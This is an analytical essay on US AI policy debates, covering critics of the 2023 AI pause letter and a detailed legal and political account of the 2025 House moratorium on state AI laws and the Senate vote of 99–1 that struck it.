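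Two months earlier, Thierer had written R Street's *Stop the AI Pause* with Brent Orrell of AEI and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. They warned that even a temporary halt could cause liberal democracies to lose their lead over China. They added that a treaty might not help, since the Soviet Union had ignored the ban on biological weapons and rapidly advanced its own program.

The best reply is to time the pause carefully. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading country stops just before it could build dangerous AI, and for slightly less time than its lead. If China were two years behind, the United States could pause for almost two years and still stay ahead. Manheim would also have restricted chip exports to countries that refused to cooperate. Neither idea is very reliable, because nobody can be sure how long the lead is or when AI will become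 dangerous, and China's own chips would eventually be good enough. Still, competition with China is a better argument against a long or badly timed pause than against every pause.

Thierer, Orrell and Meserole also listed benefits the world might lose, including earlier detection of strokes and cancers and better control of fusion reactors. But they wrongly described the letter as a call to freeze the "deployment and research" of AI. Under the pause, a hospital could still have used AI to read scans and developed better software for it. The world would have lost only the benefits that depended on models larger than GPT-4.

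Opponents of the pause thought that existing law could handle most of the risks, and that governments should write new rules for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". This is sensible when the first problems are small enough to learn from. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume the opposite about highly advanced AI. They think governments will need years to build the capacity to regulate it, and so can't wait until it exists. This is a reason to prepare early whether or not there is a pause.

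In *On Pausing AI* (2023), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer called the reaction to AI a "technopanic" and recommended an event at which the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the pause. He also endorsed a Bloomberg Opinion editorial, whose editors conceded that a brief pause would do little harm but feared that it would grow into a general opposition to progress. They called the demand for confidence in good outcomes "a formula for outright stagnation", because nobody can be fully confident about a new technology. This is a little unfair to the letter, which demanded less confidence for systems with smaller potential effects. Their complaint fits the letter's demand for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" much better.

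Thierer sometimes described his opponents, rather than his own side, as defenders of the status quo. In the June study he equated "a policy preference for the status quo" with the precautionary principle, under which regulators hold back a technology until they approve it, and said this leads to stasis. He was using "status quo" to mean the current level of technology, and he blamed cautious people for clinging to it. Yet he also wanted to keep the existing policy so that technology could change, saying that the wisest default "continues to be" a general freedom to develop AI without permission.

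### Critics who opposed both the pause and the race

Some of the letter's sharpest critics did not want to defend the trend. The institute had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, and four of its authors publicly rejected the letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that speculation about "powerful digital minds" was distracting people from harm companies were already doing. Their examples included worker exploitation, data theft, a surge in synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

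Gebru and colleagues objected to the current level of AI, which the pause would have preserved. In their view, a six-month halt on training larger models would do nothing for a worker with post-traumatic stress from filtering a chatbot's outputs, or for an artist whose work a company had already taken. Nor would the long "AI summer" that the institute promised. They also objected to the AI race, which they described as a set of decisions driven by profit rather than "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

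They agreed with the institute that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions, but they did not want academics who depended on Silicon Valley money to make them either. They wanted the people most affected by AI, such as gig workers and immigrants facing automated border controls, to have a say. They also wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output. These rules would put the burden on developers, as *Shifting the burden of proof* does, but would cover products already on sale as well as future models.

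Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They welcomed its proposal for watermarks, which would help with synthetic media, and the institute had also asked for liability when AI causes harm. A halt on larger models also does not prevent a government from regulating existing ones. Their objection is strongest as a point about attention, because a legislature busy with hypothetical future systems may never get around to the ones already in use.

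## The state-law moratorium, from House text to the 99–1 vote

In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues wanted the law to make AI companies disclose their training data. California passed a law along these lines in September 2024. Eight months later, the House voted for a bill that would probably have stopped the state from enforcing it.

The moratorium is in section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*. Unlike the pause letter, which never defined "more powerful than GPT-4", it has several pages of definitions and exceptions. Even so, people who read it closely disagreed about which state laws it covered.

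### What the clause covered

The main sentence of the clause barred states and their "political subdivisions", such as cities and counties, from enforcing any law of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would have run for ten years from the day the bill became law. President Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July 2025; had it stayed in the bill, it would have lasted until July 2035. Congress could have passed a national AI law during those ten years, but the clause did not require one, and passing one would not have ended the moratorium early.

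*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the moratorium, says that states could not have made or enforced their own AI-specific rules. But the moratorium's text mentions only enforcement. States could have kept their existing AI laws and passed new ones, but they could not have enforced any of them until the ten-year moratorium ended.

The clause also made no exception for existing laws, so it would have suspended them along with new ones. Illinois's Video Interview Act, for example, passed in 2019. It requires employers to tell applicants if AI will evaluate their video interviews, explain how it does so and get their consent. Under the moratorium, employers could have stopped asking for consent, and the state could not have enforced the requirement. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*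 (2025) lists California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah as states whose existing laws would have become unenforceable. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, nearly 100 state AI laws survived because of the Senate vote.

The drafters may have covered existing state laws as well as new ones because blocking only new laws would have left companies with all the differing rules that states had already made.

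The moratorium's definitions were broad. An "artificial intelligence system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An "automated decision system" was any calculation based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a simple result, such as a score, and that replaced or materially influenced a human decision. It did not have to involve AI, so a credit score would seem to count even if the lender's formula was much older than ChatGPT.

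Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote the state's privacy law, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the moratorium would probably apply to the law's profiling rules. Those rules never mention AI, but companies profile people with methods that range from simple regression to neural networks, and Elkins doubted that any judge or jury could decide where in that range AI begins. Collin Walke, who had led work on privacy legislation in the Oklahoma House, did not expect the moratorium to override existing privacy laws.

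A state could still have enforced a law, or part of one, in these cases:

1. The law's main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up procedures such as permits, so that people can adopt AI more easily.
2. The law puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data, documentation or civil liability, for instance), unless the requirement comes from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
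3. Any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects actual costs and treats AI like comparable systems.
4. Breaking the provision carries a criminal penalty.

Frazier and Thierer treat the first three as separate exceptions. Haykel (2025) mostly does too, in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium. But the House joined the three with "and", so under a literal reading a law would have had to meet all of them. An ordinary law against fraud would fail because its main purpose is not to help AI. A court would probably have rejected this reading, since it makes the mention of generally applicable laws almost pointless, but a company facing a large fine could still have argued for it.

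The text had been broader when it left committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May, covers any state law "regulating" AI. It does not mention interstate commerce and has no exception for criminal penalties. Its definition of an AI system also includes the words "software" and "application". The House dropped those two words, which probably changed little because the definition of an AI model still covered software.

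A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes to the main sentence and the exceptions followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help states enforce laws against child sexual abuse material. The new words about interstate commerce probably also left states free to govern their own use of AI. Haykel reviewed 16 state laws and rated only two, from California and New Hampshire, as unlikely to be blocked. Both are rules for state agencies. Haykel rated six others as likely to be blocked and the remaining eight as only "possible", which suggests the clause was hard to apply.

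The exception for criminal penalties could have had odd results. A Virginia law passed in March 2025 makes it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and lets victims sue. Under the House text, prosecutors could have kept using that law, but victims' lawsuits might have failed. A state could apparently have kept a rule by replacing a civil fine with a criminal penalty, even though the moratorium was meant to make life easier for AI companies.

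### Three laws under the clause

Colorado's AI Act would probably have become unenforceable. It requires companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess and manage the risks. These are requirements on AI systems, so the moratorium's main sentence covers them, and none of the exceptions fits. The act adds duties instead of removing obstacles, and it isn't a generally applicable law, because an employer who sorts applicants with a paper checklist owes none of those duties. Haykel reached the same conclusion because the act makes developers liable.

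If the moratorium had suspended Colorado's AI Act, the state could still have used its ordinary discrimination law against an employer whose software turned people away because of their race. But the applicant or the state would have had to notice the discrimination and prove it afterward, whereas the act makes the company look for it in advance.

A general consumer-fraud statute would very probably have survived the moratorium. Such a statute forbids deceptive claims of every kind, so it applies to a company's sales chatbot that tells customers a vitamin pill cures arthritis just as it applies to the same claim on a web page. A court could have decided that the statute does not regulate AI, or that it falls under the exception for generally applicable laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, said that states would be free to enforce laws against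 fraud and deception that did not target AI specifically. Frazier and Thierer add that courts often presume that Congress did not mean to override ordinary state powers, although lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies when a federal law expressly overrides state law.

The moratorium could have blocked AI rules that a state had added to the statute, even though the statute itself would have survived. Haykel expected it to block Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires businesses, in some circumstances, to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI. Utah could then still have punished a company for a chatbot's false claims about a pill, but probably not for failing to tell customers they were talking to a chatbot.

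The outcome for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, is the hardest of the three to predict. The act extends the state's right of publicity, which lets people control how others use their name, voice and likeness, to cover AI imitations. Haykel thought the outcome would depend on how much of the law a court considered. Tennessee would probably lose if the court considered only the 2024 changes, because it would see a rule about AI. If the court considered the whole publicity statute, it might see a general right that applies regardless of technology, and Tennessee could then argue that it had only closed a loophole.

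The exception for generally applicable laws would have made that argument harder, because it compares AI with other "models and systems", not with people. A human Elvis impersonator is neither a model nor a system, so the state would have needed to show that it treated something like sound-editing software the same way as AI. Tennessee would probably have kept its older right of publicity and lost at least some of what it added for AI, but this is far from certain. The uncertainty mattered in the Senate because Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect the act.

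### From a ban to a funding condition

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the text early on 14 May, as Bloomberg Government's *GOP Approves Spectrum Sales, AI Spending in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) reports. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had tried to remove the moratorium before the vote but failed in the House Rules Committee. Members therefore voted on the moratorium only as a small part of a huge bill whose tax and spending provisions got far more attention, so the vote is weak evidence of how many of them wanted it.

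The choice of a budget bill mattered because a "reconciliation" bill, which deals with taxes and spending, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. To prevent abuse of this shortcut, the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have no effect on the federal budget, or whose effect is merely incidental to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision breaks the rule, and it takes 60 votes to keep one that does.

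The moratorium was an obvious target because forbidding states to enforce their AI laws, such as Illinois's law on job interviews, costs the federal government nothing. The House had put the moratorium in the same section as $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI. Supporters cited this money as the moratorium's connection to the budget, but the connection was weak. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that both Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and the majority leader, John Thune, had expressed doubts about the House version.

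Cruz's committee released a different version of the moratorium on 5 June. Under it, states that kept enforcing their AI laws would not get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes a memo in which Cruz accused states of "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". The new version also dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties. Elkins thought the Senate's text would clearly suspend Minnesota's laws on revenge porn and on deepfakes in elections.

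The Senate version also included $500 million, but this was new broadband money, unrelated to the House's $500 million for computers. The parliamentarian accepted the provision on 21 June, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). People familiar with the process told Axios that setting aside $25 million for service agreements on AI infrastructure had helped. Congress's budget office could then estimate a small cost for parts of the section. With a few small sums attached, a major change in who may regulate AI qualified as a budget item. By this time the drafters were calling the moratorium a "temporary pause", though its proposed length was still ten years.

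Senators then argued about how much money a state could lose. Cruz said states could lose only their share of the new $500 million, while Democrats thought the existing program of about $42 billion was also at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the legal think tank LawAI, agreed with the Democrats about that week's draft, which let the Commerce Department take back any broadband grant from a state that broke the moratorium's terms, including grants from the $42.45 billion already committed. Divided equally among fifty states, the new money comes to $10 million each and the old money to about $850 million. A state that accepted the $10 million and later enforced a law the moratorium covered, even by mistake, could have lost both.

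The parliamentarian asked the committee to clarify the point, and Cruz issued a revised text on 25 June. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that the new text called the moratorium "voluntary" and a temporary pause. The parliamentarian accepted a narrower version on 27 June, according to News From The States. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, still believed the moratorium held the $42 billion hostage.

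Calling the Senate text "voluntary" was accurate in one respect, because a state could turn down the new money and keep enforcing its laws, whereas the House text gave states no choice. If "status quo" means who has authority, the Senate version was a smaller departure from it. But Bullock and Arnold pointed out that under the earlier draft, a state might have been exposed even if it refused the new money. If the Commerce Department took back the state's old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to accept the moratorium to get that money again. They also thought companies could probably have sued to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws, as airlines had done under a similarly worded 1978 law. In that case, a state that had taken the money could not have relied on federal officials choosing not to enforce the moratorium.

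Blackburn had objected to the moratorium since May, when she said Congress should pass its own protections before it stopped states from enforcing theirs. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. Axios (2025) reported that it cut the moratorium from ten years to five and made exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn dropped her plan to remove the provision.

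The exceptions covered a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second LawAI analysis published that evening, concluded that the compromise would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is almost entirely about AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took a more relaxed view, describing the change as simply naming a few kinds of exempt laws. Arnold and Bullock have the better argument, because a rule against cloning voices with AI can hardly avoid burdening AI more than other technologies, and a court would have had to give the condition some meaning.

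The deal lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew late on Monday. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. On the Senate floor, she listed bills on privacy and deepfakes that Congress had failed to pass and said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." Cruz replied that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Cruz blamed outside interests for its collapse, then urged the Senate to take the moratorium out of the bill.

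### What 99–1 measured

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, during an all-night session. Cruz, who had spent a month trying to save the moratorium, voted to strike it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, had given up on it by the time of the vote. Axios reports that he suggested a voice vote, in which senators call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records who said what. Blackburn, who opposed the moratorium, wanted her colleagues on the record and asked for the recorded vote that produced the 99–1 count. Without her request, the AI amendment would probably have passed by voice vote, as a Medicaid amendment did sixteen minutes later.

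Reports from the time suggest that the real division was much closer than 99–1. The Senate Press Gallery's log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), shows that the next amendment, on wind and solar power, lost 47–53 on party lines, so the Democrats and their allies had 47 votes. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that four Republicans, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed the moratorium from the beginning. If those four had joined all 47 Democrats and allies in voting to remove it, and everyone else had voted to keep it, the result would have been 51–49.

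This is a rough estimate, and it probably understates the opposition. Inside Privacy names Susan Collins of Maine as another Republican behind the amendment, and if she was not one of the four, the estimate becomes 52–48. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, since 17 Republican governors opposed the provision. But some of the Republicans who objected might have accepted a shorter version or one that left broadband money alone. A split in the low fifties to high forties fits the reporting far better than near-unanimity.

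The margin was so narrow that Blackburn may well have held the deciding vote. An amendment fails on a tie, as three did during the same session. If she had stuck to the deal, the other three Republicans and the 47 Democrats would have had exactly 50 votes, one too few to remove the moratorium unless Collins or another senator joined them. This would explain why Cruz agreed to halve the length of the moratorium to win over one senator, and why he gave up as soon as he lost her. His allies would have gained nothing by voting for a provision that was going to lose anyway.

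Keeping the moratorium could also have led the House to reject the whole bill, which it had first passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the House members who said they would not approve the final version if it still contained the moratorium. A senator who strongly favored the moratorium but cared more about tax cuts therefore had a good reason to vote with Blackburn to remove it. Tillis had less reason to worry about the bill failing, because he voted against it later that day.

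The vote on the amendment also settled a narrower question than whether Congress should override state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes the text that senators removed as the ten-year version, because the five-year compromise was never added to the bill. Some Republicans disliked the threat to their states' internet grants. Cantwell wanted a national framework for AI, and Blackburn wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy before it blocked the states. Both could have voted for some form of preemption at another time. The 99–1 vote is therefore poor evidence that 99 senators thought states should be free to regulate AI, though opponents of the moratorium can fairly cite it as proof that the measure had become impossible to defend by the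 early hours of 1 July.

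## Why supporters saw the state-law moratorium as keeping the market open

Thirteen months before the Senate vote, Adam Thierer argued for the opposite of what the pause letter had requested. Some critics wanted to pause AI development, he wrote on 29 May 2024, but "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals". Thierer (2024) attached the article to his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following week. He said this pause, which he called a learning period, would give innovators breathing space. He thought this mattered most for small companies and for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. He also expected it to give policymakers and technical experts time to find out which problems needed rules and to test their predictions before legislating.

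The learning period would have bound every level of government. Thierer opposed a new general AI regulator, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and he wanted Congress to override state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws would have stayed in force, and officials could "fill gaps as necessary". Federal agencies would have reviewed how their existing rules applied to AI. Thierer expected states to keep authority over some of their traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

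If the status quo means the AI laws that exist on a given date, a moratorium comes close to freezing it. The House text was not a true freeze, because it let Congress and federal agencies make new AI rules and suspended existing state laws. Five weeks before the House committee published its first draft, Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, told the same committee that a moratorium would not stop "pre-existing laws" from applying to AI. But he also listed Colorado's AI Act, which the governor had signed a year earlier, among the measures a moratorium might limit, so it was somewhat unclear which existing laws his version would leave alone.

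Thierer supported the House version anyway, and other supporters described it as if it were his learning period. In AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), Will Rinehart wrote that it "simply stops states from creating new, AI-only regulations for a while". That describes the learning period better than the House text, which blocked the enforcement of old laws as well as new ones. Supporters who sincerely called the moratorium a pause were probably often picturing the learning period. Rinehart also thought ten years was too long and would have been content with five.

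### A thousand bills

Supporters thought that the states were the ones changing things. In his April filing, Thierer counted 743 AI bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. The total passed 1,000 in May. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, worked this out as almost eight new bills a day and called it "unprecedented" for a technology that most Americans had not yet used in a substantive way. They gave no figures for earlier technologies, but the growth was real. State legislators had introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a count by a firm that tracks state bills. (MultiState lists 635 state bills and 107 federal ones for 2024, so Thierer's 743 seems to combine the two.)

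Most state AI bills fail. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives a final count of 1,208 bills introduced that year, of which 144 became law, up from 99 in 2024. The number of bills nearly doubled, while new laws rose by 45%.

These totals also depend on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes bills that set up study groups, fund AI education, regulate self-driving cars or protect people's access to computing. Frazier and Thierer praised a bill of this last kind, known as "right to compute", that Montana had just passed, so the totals that raised alarm included some bills they liked. Just before the Senate vote, Brookings' *How Different States Are Approaching AI* (2025) counted only 260 measures, 22 of which had passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop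 or use AI. It found 210, about 20 of which passed.

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 of the 136 laws states had enacted by late November put no mandate on private companies that build or use AI. Many of these dealt with deepfakes, and others set rules for how government agencies use AI. Only 26 laws put duties on companies, and most of those were narrow. A Nevada law, for example, stops a utility from letting AI make the final decision to cut off someone's service in an emergency. The bills that worried Thierer most were the dozens of "comprehensive" ones on algorithmic discrimination, and all of them failed, according to the *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) from CSMaP, a research center at New York University.

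Some people who disliked state AI laws also thought the figure of 1,000 bills was misleading. Dean Ball, who had warned early about a flood of state laws, wrote in his newsletter that "the vast majority" of the bills were not worth worrying about (*What's up with the States?*, 2025). He estimated that several dozen would really regulate anything, which he still considered a lot. Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, estimated that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He would have been surprised if more than about 40 bills a year mattered for the most advanced AI.

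The number of bills is therefore a good measure of legislators' interest in AI but not of how much they were regulating it. It also doesn't settle who was departing from the status quo. States were adding AI laws, though only a few dozen modest ones, while the moratorium would have broken the trend of adding them. That trend has continued since the Senate vote, with more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

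### What would a patchwork cost?

Even a few state laws can create a patchwork if they differ. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of New York's RAISE Act, a bill that would have required an outside auditor to inspect AI labs every year. If a handful of states passed their own versions, labs might need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. State bills also had different definitions of "high-risk" AI, and even of AI itself. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to. Sam Altman told senators in May 2025 that he found it "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules, and that this "will slow us down". In this argument, the status quo is that AI companies build one product and offer it across the country.

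Privacy law shows that the worry is reasonable. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and 19 states now have privacy laws, each with its own requirements. A senior policy executive at a large technology company told Rinehart that the company would be legally "defensible" but might never be "technically compliant".

The burden added by a patchwork of state laws is much harder to estimate. Suppose that ten states each require a risk assessment that takes 120 hours. A company spends 120 hours in total if all ten accept the same assessment, and 1,200 hours if each requires its own. The patchwork adds only the extra 1,080 hours, because a single rule would still require the first 120. The available estimates mostly measure the burden of having a rule at all.

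Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, started from California's official cost estimates for new privacy rules. The state's economists asked people in the industry how long a risk assessment would take, and settled on 120 hours in the first year at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law the rule would cover, so they calculated the total for 25%, 50% and 100% of them. The average was $207 million for the first year, and they estimated $31–62 million for each later year. A separate rule on automated decisions would cost another $835 million in the first year.

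Rinehart suspected that these figures were too low, so he asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the risk assessment, Claude and Grok gave 400–580 hours in the first year, while ChatGPT gave 90–250. He called all the estimates "heroic", which is fair, since chatbots have no experience of compliance work.

His ten-year totals also look about ten times too high. Using the official figures, he puts the cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4–7 billion, but $207 million in the first year and $62 million in each of the next nine comes to only $765 million before discounting. His total of $18–28 billion for the rule on automated decisions seems to have the same problem. The hours per company are more useful than these totals, but they cover only one state's rules and don't show how much extra work a second or third state would create.

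After the Senate vote, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, used an economic model to extend the effects of Colorado's AI Act to the whole country (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). In one version, small businesses invest slightly less in AI and the country loses 92,000 jobs. In another, productivity falls by 1%, as a Colorado think tank had projected for that state, and the country loses up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. Because the model gives every state the same law, it estimates the cost of strict regulation, and a single federal law with the same requirements would cost just as much. The Chamber nevertheless attributed the losses to the patchwork of differing state laws.

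Crenshaw and Richards also argue that the strictest state's law in effect binds national companies. If so, a company can follow that law everywhere and ignore the differences between states. This may be expensive, and it lets one state decide for the others, but it is a different problem from having to follow 50 sets of rules, and may have been the more realistic one. By the summer of 2025, New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act without the audit requirement, and Ball found that it mostly matched a California bill on the same subject. He thought it was still "unresolved" how much state laws would harm the AI industry. The patchwork argument is plausible, but nobody had measured how much the differences between state laws would burden companies.

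### The internet as a precedent

In May 2025, the day before the House vote, Thierer asked a House subcommittee whether AI would be "born free" or born in a "regulatory cage". He said the internet had largely been born free because Congress and the Clinton administration decided in the 1990s not to solve every imaginable problem in advance. He gave that decision much of the credit for a digital economy that produced over $4 trillion of output and supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022. On this view, Americans have for about thirty years built new digital technology first and regulated it later if they had to, and a state that makes AI companies assess their systems in advance departs from that status quo.

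Frazier and Thierer used the same history to answer the more specific complaint that H.R. 1 would remove state protections without adding federal ones. They argued that Congress had done this before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state rules that kept companies from offering telecommunications services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 blocked "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce and internet access. Neither law replaced the state rules with a new federal system; Congress left the field "mostly free to develop" and relied on existing law to deal with problems.

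These precedents are real but much narrower than the moratorium. The 1998 act stopped states from putting a special tax on an online bookshop, but they could still regulate how the bookshop used its customers' personal data, which is why 19 states could later pass privacy laws. The 1996 act left telecommunications under an existing federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and AI has no equivalent. The 1996 act is also not a great example of restraint, since Thierer himself complained in 2024 that the commission mostly ignored the act's instructions to hold back and kept overregulating.

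It is also hard to know how much of the internet's success came from light regulation. Thierer mainly compares the United States with Europe, which he says "decimated" its digital sector with rules, but the two differ in many other ways. Others see the internet's early freedom as a reason to regulate AI sooner. Rinehart had heard "countless times" from people in AI policy that lawmakers had moved too slowly on social media and must not repeat the mistake.

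Thierer's article also cited an older provision of communications law, under which anyone who opposes a new technology or service "shall have the burden to demonstrate" that it is against the public interest. This reverses the pause letter's burden of proof. Thierer admitted, however, that the commission mostly ignored that provision too.

### Was there a gap for states to fill?

Frazier and Thierer said there would be "no regulatory vacuum for core protections" under the moratorium, because federal law and generally applicable state law would still have covered AI. They quoted Lina Khan, President Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The status quo here is regulation under ordinary law, which the moratorium was meant to leave unchanged.

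The claim works well for familiar wrongs that people commit with new tools, such as fraud by chatbot, but less well for harms specific to AI. Lichfield argued that nobody can predict all the uses of such a general technology, so it "might make possible harms that no existing legislation contemplates". Frazier and Thierer came fairly close to conceding this in May, when they wrote that AI had often "amplified and accelerated" the harms that existing law addresses. They mentioned a lawsuit alleging that AI products had contributed to a young user's suicide.

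The parents in a case like that can sue under ordinary law, but only after their child has died. A California law from later in 2025 is meant to work earlier. It requires companies that run companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, to have a plan for conversations about suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break. General laws on defective products don't spell out these duties.

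Frazier and Thierer advised states to write their new laws in technology-neutral terms. They suggested that a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" that lenders use, instead of passing a law against AI discrimination in lending. Even this probably would not have worked, because the House text also restricted rules on automated decision systems. The advice is also hard to follow for companion chatbots, since it is hard to write a rule about software that imitates a friend without mentioning the software. Thierer's learning period allowed officials to fill gaps as they found them, but under the House text, a state that found a gap specific to AI would usually have had to wait for Congress to fill it.

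### Polis and Obernolte

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, endorsed the moratorium in May 2025, about a year after signing his state's AI Act. Ball took this as the best evidence that the act was badly flawed, since a Democrat with national ambitions was backing a Republican plan that would have reduced his own power.

But Polis had changed his mind less than it seems. When he signed the act, he warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime" and that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition. He asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would override state laws. In 2025 his office again criticized the patchwork, saying it would leave consumers worse off, and called for "a true 50-state solution to smart AI protections". He also wanted Colorado's legislators to hold a special session to fix the act, and that August they delayed the act until June 2026.

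Polis wanted the power to regulate AI to move from the states to Congress, so he was not defending the status quo on who held authority. He wanted Congress to replace state protections with strong national ones, whereas Thierer thought existing law already covered most harms. But if Congress had done nothing, Colorado could have gone ten years without either state or national protections. Rinehart thought this unlikely because lawmakers in Washington would no longer be able to use the states as an excuse for avoiding hard decisions. The moratorium might have pushed Congress to act, but companies that no longer had to worry about state laws would also have had less reason to ask for a federal one.

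Representative Jay Obernolte, who had co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, said that AI was "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". In his view, the moratorium would have left authority with Congress, where it already belonged. He thought that 50 sets of state rules would be "an enormous barrier to entry" for new companies. Obernolte wanted Congress to do most of the regulating, and this is a good argument for national rules, but it is a weaker one for ten years in which there might be none.

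The states' laws might also have helped Congress learn how to regulate AI. Lichfield found it hard to imagine a better way to learn than "running 50 experiments at once". Thierer (2025) answered this kind of argument in testimony that September, saying that states stop being laboratories when one or two large ones impose their rules on everyone else.

Obernolte's later work partly supports Lichfield's view. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the three-year preemption draft. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it includes federal rules for the most advanced models, which Goodwin notes follow an approach several states had already developed. California passed the first law of this kind three months after the Senate vote. Under the House text, the state probably could not have enforced it, and Congress would have had less experience to learn from.

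## Why opponents saw the state-law moratorium as the departure

Many opponents' main objection was that the moratorium would have taken away power states already had to protect their residents from AI. Jay Obernolte acknowledged this loss of power two days before the House vote, when he said it was "not shocking" that states would oppose "the federal government taking away some of their authorities", as Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reports.

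Opponents also complained that laws already in force would lose their effect, and that Congress had written nothing to replace them. In their letter to Congress, the state attorneys general warned that consumers would lose "rights currently held in many states" and that they themselves could not fulfill "their mandate to protect consumers". These are separate complaints, one about the level of protection and the other about the attorneys general's authority. If Congress had replaced every state AI law with a stricter national one, consumers would have kept their rights, but the attorneys general might still have lost their authority.

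### Who had the power to decide

Forty attorneys general from both parties signed the letter, sent on 16 May 2025. (PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) says 49, but Privacy Daily and the Senate Democrats who quoted the letter say 40.) Two days earlier, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) had called the moratorium a "significant overreach into states' authority". It argued that legislatures had to stay flexible because AI's effects on fraud, schools and jobs were still changing. NCSL counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states that year and treated them as evidence that the states were doing their job, whereas Thierer used similar counts to show how fast the states were changing the rules.

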